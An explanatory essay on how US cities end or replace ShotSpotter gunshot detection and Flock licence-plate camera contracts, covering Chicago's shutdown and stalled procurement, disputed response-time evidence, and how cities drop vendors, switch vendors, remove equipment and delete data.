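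Before the contract's notice date, council members need to know how many alerts police confirmed, how often a camera supplied the first lead, and what the service cost, including officers' time. The police should also export the data while the city still has an account. In June 2026, Chicago's council was still discussing how to evaluate ShotSpotter, partly because the city does not own the data the system collected, according to CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council finding ShotSpotter replacement*.

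The city also has to decide what, if anything, will replace the technology. Fitchburg, Wisconsin, declined to renew its Flock contract for 2027 and gave its police 120 days to find a provider with more control over data access (Lee, 2026, *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*). That may be long enough for a cooperative purchase, but probably not for an open competition. A city that wants competing bids should start at least a year before the contract ends.

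### Chicago turns off ShotSpotter

Mayor Brandon Johnson had campaigned on ending Chicago's use of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. In February 2024 he announced that the city would not renew its $49 million contract but would keep the service until late September, according to the Associated Press' *Chicago to stop using controversial gunshot detection technology this year*. The contract expired that Friday, so the city needed ShotSpotter's maker, SoundThinking, to agree to several more months. The company was in a strong bargaining position because it was losing the customer anyway and the mayor had publicly committed to a September end date.

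South Side Weekly reported that the two sides reached a last-minute deal to extend the contract through November. The deal covered alerts until September and then a 60-day transition. At the old rate of about $8.9 million a year, nine months would have cost around $6.7 million. A mayor who negotiates the extension before making the announcement has a better chance of keeping the old rate.

In September 2024, Chicago's city council voted 33–14 for an ordinance to keep ShotSpotter, the city's gunshot detection system, but Mayor Johnson vetoed it, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Gunshot detection system to be launched in Chicago’s Back of the Yards*. An override would have taken 34 of the council's 50 votes. The ordinance would have let Police Superintendent Larry Snelling negotiate a contract without the mayor. Snelling supported ShotSpotter, but Johnson had appointed him and could fire him.

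A working group of city officials, activists and others also advised the mayor to keep the contract until an alternative was ready. Some members refused to sign the group's recommendations unless they included this one. When the city released the group's documents, it blacked out the slide listing that recommendation, but South Side Weekly obtained the slide separately.

The alerts stopped on 22 September 2024. The same day, the city issued a request for information, which asks vendors what they could offer but does not invite bids (City of Chicago, *Mayor Brandon Johnson Announces Request for Information*, 2024). Bids for a new system came in about seven months later. The mayor's announcement had come in February, seven months before the shutdown, so the city might have had bids by September if it had started asking then.

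### Two years without a replacement

Chicago issued its request for proposals in February 2025, and nine companies, including SoundThinking, had submitted bids by April. The city asked for a citywide system that reports incident locations to police within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy, according to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*. The article adds that it is unclear whether any product meets those requirements.

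The time limit is realistic, since SoundThinking says its alerts typically take about 45 seconds. The accuracy requirement is unclear until the city defines accuracy. New York's 90% target, for example, doesn't count false alerts.

Covering all of Chicago with gunshot sensors would make accurate alerts harder to achieve and raise the cost. The neighbourhoods that never had sensors have fewer shootings but probably about as many fireworks, so a larger share of alerts there would be false. At ShotSpotter's usual price per square mile, covering the city's roughly 230 square miles would cost about $15–20 million a year. The 2026 budget had $5 million that could go towards a system, down from $9 million in 2025. Citywide coverage would at least avoid singling out Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but most of the extra money would go to places with little gunfire.

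Any new system will also need rules on what officers may do after an alert. Chicago agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a lawsuit alleging that police used ShotSpotter alerts as a pretext to stop and search people nearby. It will pay another $500,000 to a man whom prosecutors charged with murder in 2020 based on an alert.

In June 2026 the city's chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, told council members that a complex purchase like this typically takes two years, which would mean a contract in February 2027. Brian Hopkins, who chairs the Public Safety Committee, thought she could finish within 90 days. Roberts declined to discuss the bids because the talks were confidential. Confidentiality protects a fair competition, but it left the council unable to tell whether staff were negotiating hard or waiting for Mayor Johnson, who had said in February that he would not sign a contract until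 the city could "find something that works".

In October Roberts announced that the city would start testing a new system in six South and West Side police districts by 3 November, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Some council members called the test a delaying tactic. WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that on 10 November she told them the city had halted its plan to test one company's system and would test products from several companies instead. Testing several is a better design because the city can compare them on its own streets, but she gave no firm start date.

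In a non-binding vote on 3 November, nearly 72% of voters supported bringing back gunshot detection. The question described technology that "informs first responders when gunshots are detected" (Reed, 2026, *Gunshot detection tech's future on Chicago ballots as Johnson pushes pilot*). It mentioned neither the cost nor false alerts. Some voters may also have taken "first responders" to include paramedics, although Chicago never used ShotSpotter to dispatch them.

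In a September poll of 1,108 adults for WTTW News, 69% thought a detection system was likely to speed up police responses, but 59% thought it was likely to send officers to gunfire that had not happened, and 52% expected more unjustified arrests. Black and Latino respondents were more supportive than white respondents and less worried about these side effects. Johnson therefore can't assume that residents of Black and Latino neighbourhoods share his view that the system leads to overpolicing there, though their support doesn't disprove it.

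On 18 November the council voted 43–7 to give Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. By 3 December there was still no contract, and more than half the council wanted ShotSpotter back temporarily, according to Focal News' *Chicago City Council to Weigh Divvy Contract Extension and Gunshot Detection Pilot* (2026). Officials said by then that such purchases take two to three years, so the search could last until February 2028.

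### Did other emergency responses get faster?

In May 2026 the UChicago Justice Project, led by the sociologist Robert Vargas, published a comparison of police response times before and after Chicago's shutdown. It covered the most urgent calls, excluding gunshots. In beats (small patrol areas) that had sensors, the average response was 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before. Response times in the other beats also improved, by about half as much.

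Subtracting the improvement in beats without sensors gives

4.22 − 2.04 = 2.18 minutes.

About two minutes is therefore the most that this comparison can attribute to the shutdown, and even that is uncertain. In a rebuttal, SoundThinking pointed out that the study compared spring and summer with autumn and winter, and used the project's own data to calculate the gap for each month. Grouping those months gives the following averages, where a plus sign means that responses were slower in the beats with sensors:

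| Period | Gap between beats with and without sensors |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | −0.6 minutes |
| April to June 2024 | +1.6 |
| July and August 2024 | about 0 |
| October and November 2024 | −0.6 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | −2.4 |

The beats with sensors had already caught up in July, more than two months before the shutdown. The largest change came in December, when there is normally less gunfire and the alerts would have taken up less of officers' time anyway. If ending the alerts had freed officers for other calls, the largest change should have come right after the shutdown.

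SoundThinking calls this a seasonal pattern, though one year of data can't show that it recurs. The project also compared January to September 2024 with the same months of 2025, which removes most of the effect of season. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in beats with sensors and 1.10 in the others, a difference of 1.26 minutes. This casts doubt on the company's claim that a proper year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect.

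But other things changed between those years. Violent crime fell sharply in 2025, and the police and violence prevention groups were concentrating on many of the same neighbourhoods. Fewer emergencies there would also have left officers freer to respond. The project gave no margins of error, so the 1.26 minutes could partly be chance. Its result fits the delays that Topper and Ferrazares found after the sensors arrived, which makes an effect more plausible, but their study remains the better evidence.

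SoundThinking also objected that the study left out gunshot calls. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of whether other emergencies got a faster response, but it means the results don't cover wounded people whom police now reach later, or not at all because nobody called.

Vargas told the council that he had not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report*. He defended looking at all urgent calls by saying that the company had sold ShotSpotter as a way to reduce crime, and he promised a causal analysis for August. Johnson had cited the report as proof that his approach was working.

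Homicides fell by about 29% across Chicago in 2025 and by about 32% in the 12 neighbourhoods that had sensors, according to WTTW News. Killings did not visibly surge after the shutdown, but nobody knows whether they would have fallen further with the sensors on.

Chicago could have learned more by turning the sensors off in a few randomly chosen districts at a time. The city had already arranged a several-month extension, and a staggered shutdown could have fit within it.

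### Detroit buys time

Detroit asked for competing bids while keeping its existing service, ShotSpotter. Three companies had responded by 31 March 2026: SoundThinking, Motorola Solutions and Eagle Protection Agency, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter*. The police needed more time to review the offers, so the council voted 5–4 in June to keep ShotSpotter only until the end of March 2027.

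Council President James Tate, who had supported ShotSpotter in the past, voted no because of the $2.1 million price. He said the company, SoundThinking, had refused to renegotiate, saying it was already giving the city a deal, WRGA reported. SoundThinking had little reason to offer a discount, since the city's only alternative was to go without. Gabriela Santiago-Romero, who also voted no, had not seen data showing that the system worked. An assistant police chief told the council that officers had responded to an alert when nobody had called 911 and found a gunshot victim alive.

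A short extension is reasonable if the city uses the time to answer such doubts. Detroit could ask all three bidders to run their systems on the same streets. It could also record what officers find after each alert. If it does neither, the council will have no better evidence when it faces the same argument in March.

The city council in Springfield, Illinois, withdrew a proposed three-year, $1.1 million ShotSpotter renewal on 1 September 2026 while the mayor sought better terms, according to Gardner Lara (2026), in *ShotSpotter stalls*. Delaying a renewal gives a city more leverage if the vendor fears losing the contract and the city can manage without the service.

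Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted in May 2026 to end its use of ShotSpotter. Ending the service avoids the cost of an extension but is harder to undo than extending it. If the council changes its mind, it may have to seek new bids and wait for a vendor to install sensors, as Chicago's council has found.

### Cities that dropped Flock and cities that kept it

Far more cities have left Flock than ShotSpotter. In December 2025, EFF's *Procurement Power* (2025) counted at least 23 local governments that had ended, cancelled or rejected Flock programs that year. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, later counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021. Of these, 165 left in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including 90 in August, according to TechSpot (2026).

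In the most recent count, the Institute for Justice (2026) listed 284 local governments that had cancelled plate reader contracts by 22 October 2026. The count covers contracts with any vendor and leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched vendors, so it can't be compared directly with the Secure Justice figure.

Both groups campaign against the technology, but they list public decisions that anyone can check. Flock's figures are harder to verify. A spokesperson said that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, while chief executive Garrett Langley put the ratio for customers at seven to one. The company did not say how many new customers it had, but it says more than 5,000 communities use its products. If so, the 214 departures are about 4% of that total. These counts also treat a village with a few cameras the same as San Diego, which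 ended a network at 500 locations.

Santa Cruz's council voted 6–1 to stop using Flock's cameras, although its police chief said they had helped officers make 26 arrests in about 16 months. One member proposed keeping the cameras and sharing data only with nearby counties that had similar values, but nobody seconded this. In Columbia, Missouri, the council voted 5–2 in November against renewing its Flock contract, after dozens of residents urged it to leave (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*).

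Albany, California, received six proposals for plate readers but bought nothing. Staff recommended Motorola, with 24 cameras instead of Flock's 34. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that four council members rejected the Motorola contract on 8 September and a fifth abstained, three days before the Flock contract was due to expire. This was a legitimate result, since a request for proposals should not commit a council to buying. But Albany could have saved its staff and six companies some work by first asking whether the council wanted plate readers at all.

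Other cities used a renewal to change the terms. Cleveland's six-month extension in July came with a promise of safeguards. Dunwoody, Georgia, which has used Flock since 2019, delayed its vote twice over security, privacy and employees' access to private cameras, then renewed after negotiating more safeguards. Mayor Lynn Deutsch told Lee that 85% of the city's crime occurred in its commercial core, and that the city had lost stores and hundreds of jobs to shoplifting.

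### Why they left

Officials have given five main reasons for ending or opposing these contracts, often several at once. They differ in whether another vendor could solve the problem:

| Reason | Example | Would a new vendor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Tate's vote in Detroit | Yes, if it charges less |
| Effectiveness | Chicago and New Orleans on ShotSpotter | Only if its measured results are better |
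| Data sharing | Fitchburg and Mountain View on Flock | Possibly, if the city controls who can search |
| Misuse by police | San Diego on Flock | Not much, because police can misuse any search tool |
| Distrust of the vendor | Santa Cruz on Flock | Yes, unless residents distrust every vendor |

Arguments about ShotSpotter were mostly about cost and effectiveness, while those about Flock were mostly about data and trust. The difference makes sense because a false gunshot alert mainly wastes police time, whereas a plate reader can reveal where someone has been even when it works perfectly. Better crime statistics would therefore not have changed many votes against Flock.

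Cost can still matter when cities decide whether to renew plate reader contracts. El Cerrito, California, will save $315,000 over three years because its council voted 3–2 not to renew, according to the ACLU, which had submitted comments to the council. Cost may not have been the reason for the vote.

Distrust can outlast the problem that caused it, and a vendor with a clean record can lose a contract because of what happened under the previous vendor. Mayor Becky Daggett of Flagstaff, Arizona, at first hoped that stricter rules would let the city keep its cameras, but she told NPR (2026) that she came to see that residents had lost trust in Flock. In Albany, Councilman John Miki wanted police to have good tools but voted against Motorola because residents distrusted the companies that collect the data, or feared that others would get hold of it.

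State politicians also acted against the cameras. In late August 2026, Texas's governor blocked state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and Florida barred plate readers from state highways. Both governors are Republicans, so the opposition now extends beyond cities worried about a Republican administration's immigration policy. Several Florida sheriffs then ended their contracts, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). Some of the rise in August may be due to local officials following their governor.

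### Switching vendor

Denver dropped Flock and signed a one-year deal with Axon, which also sells Tasers and body cameras. Axon's chief executive told investors that many police agencies wanted to switch to Axon because of its privacy controls, but the company would not say how many had switched, according to *Flock Safety alternatives* (Diaz, 2026).

Langley called Denver's choice a "head-scratcher" because Axon works with federal immigration authorities. Axon has contracts with the Department of Homeland Security for products such as body cameras and Tasers, but selling equipment to an agency is different from letting it search a city's plate records. Denver should care more about whether outside agencies can search its data and who can change that setting.

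Matthew Guariglia of EFF told Diaz that a switch replaces "one color of camera for another color of camera". The new cameras do still record every passing car. Switching can reduce the risk if the new contract requires shorter data retention or sharing with fewer agencies, but a city could often get those terms from its current vendor, so it should compare the two vendors' terms before paying for new equipment. Denver's one-year term at least lets the city check Axon's promises before committing further.

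Los Angeles tried to renegotiate its contract with Flock without switching vendors. In July 2026 its police said they would not renew because the contract gave the company ownership of data collected in the city. Negotiations were still under way in early September. An audit had also found that in two months the police investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen, The Record reported. Better ownership terms would not address those errors, so the city would also need a standard for false alerts.

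### Removing the equipment and deleting the data

Equipment may keep working after a contract ends. In April 2024, South Side Weekly and WIRED reported that ShotSpotter keeps listening for gunfire after its contracts expire. According to the Chicago working group's notes, the city could remove sensors from public property but not from private property. A contract should therefore require the vendor to switch off every sensor when the contract ends, and to obtain from private owners the right to remove sensors on their property.

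Removing cameras is cheap when the buyer and vendor cooperate. Evanston, Illinois, had Flock remove 19 cameras in August 2025, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*. Monroe County, Indiana, cancelled its contract more than a year early and agreed to spend $3,000 to remove six cameras, or $500 each, according to Young Americans for Liberty, which campaigns against Flock.

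Work crews in one US county took down 120 defunct Flock cameras after the company failed to meet its "contractual obligations", according to TechRadar's *Work crews remove 120 defunct Flock cameras in US county*. At Monroe County's price, removing that many cameras would cost about $60,000. A contract can set a removal deadline and let the city do the work at the vendor's expense if the vendor misses it. Until the cameras are removed, the city can cover them, as the chair of Santa Cruz's ACLU chapter suggested after the vote there.

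Tempe, Arizona, cut off automatic data sharing with other police agencies before it ended its Flock program in August 2026. The system keeps the remaining plate records for a limited time, then deletes them unless they belong to an open case, according to Fortune (2026). That order is sensible because outside agencies can't search the old records before they are deleted. A city should also get written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the records and any backups.

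Tempe will also close the public website that reported how police used the cameras. Before closing such a site, a city should save those figures and its full search logs, even as it deletes the plate records. Without the logs, an investigator would have little to examine if misuse were discovered only later, as San Diego's internal affairs searches were.
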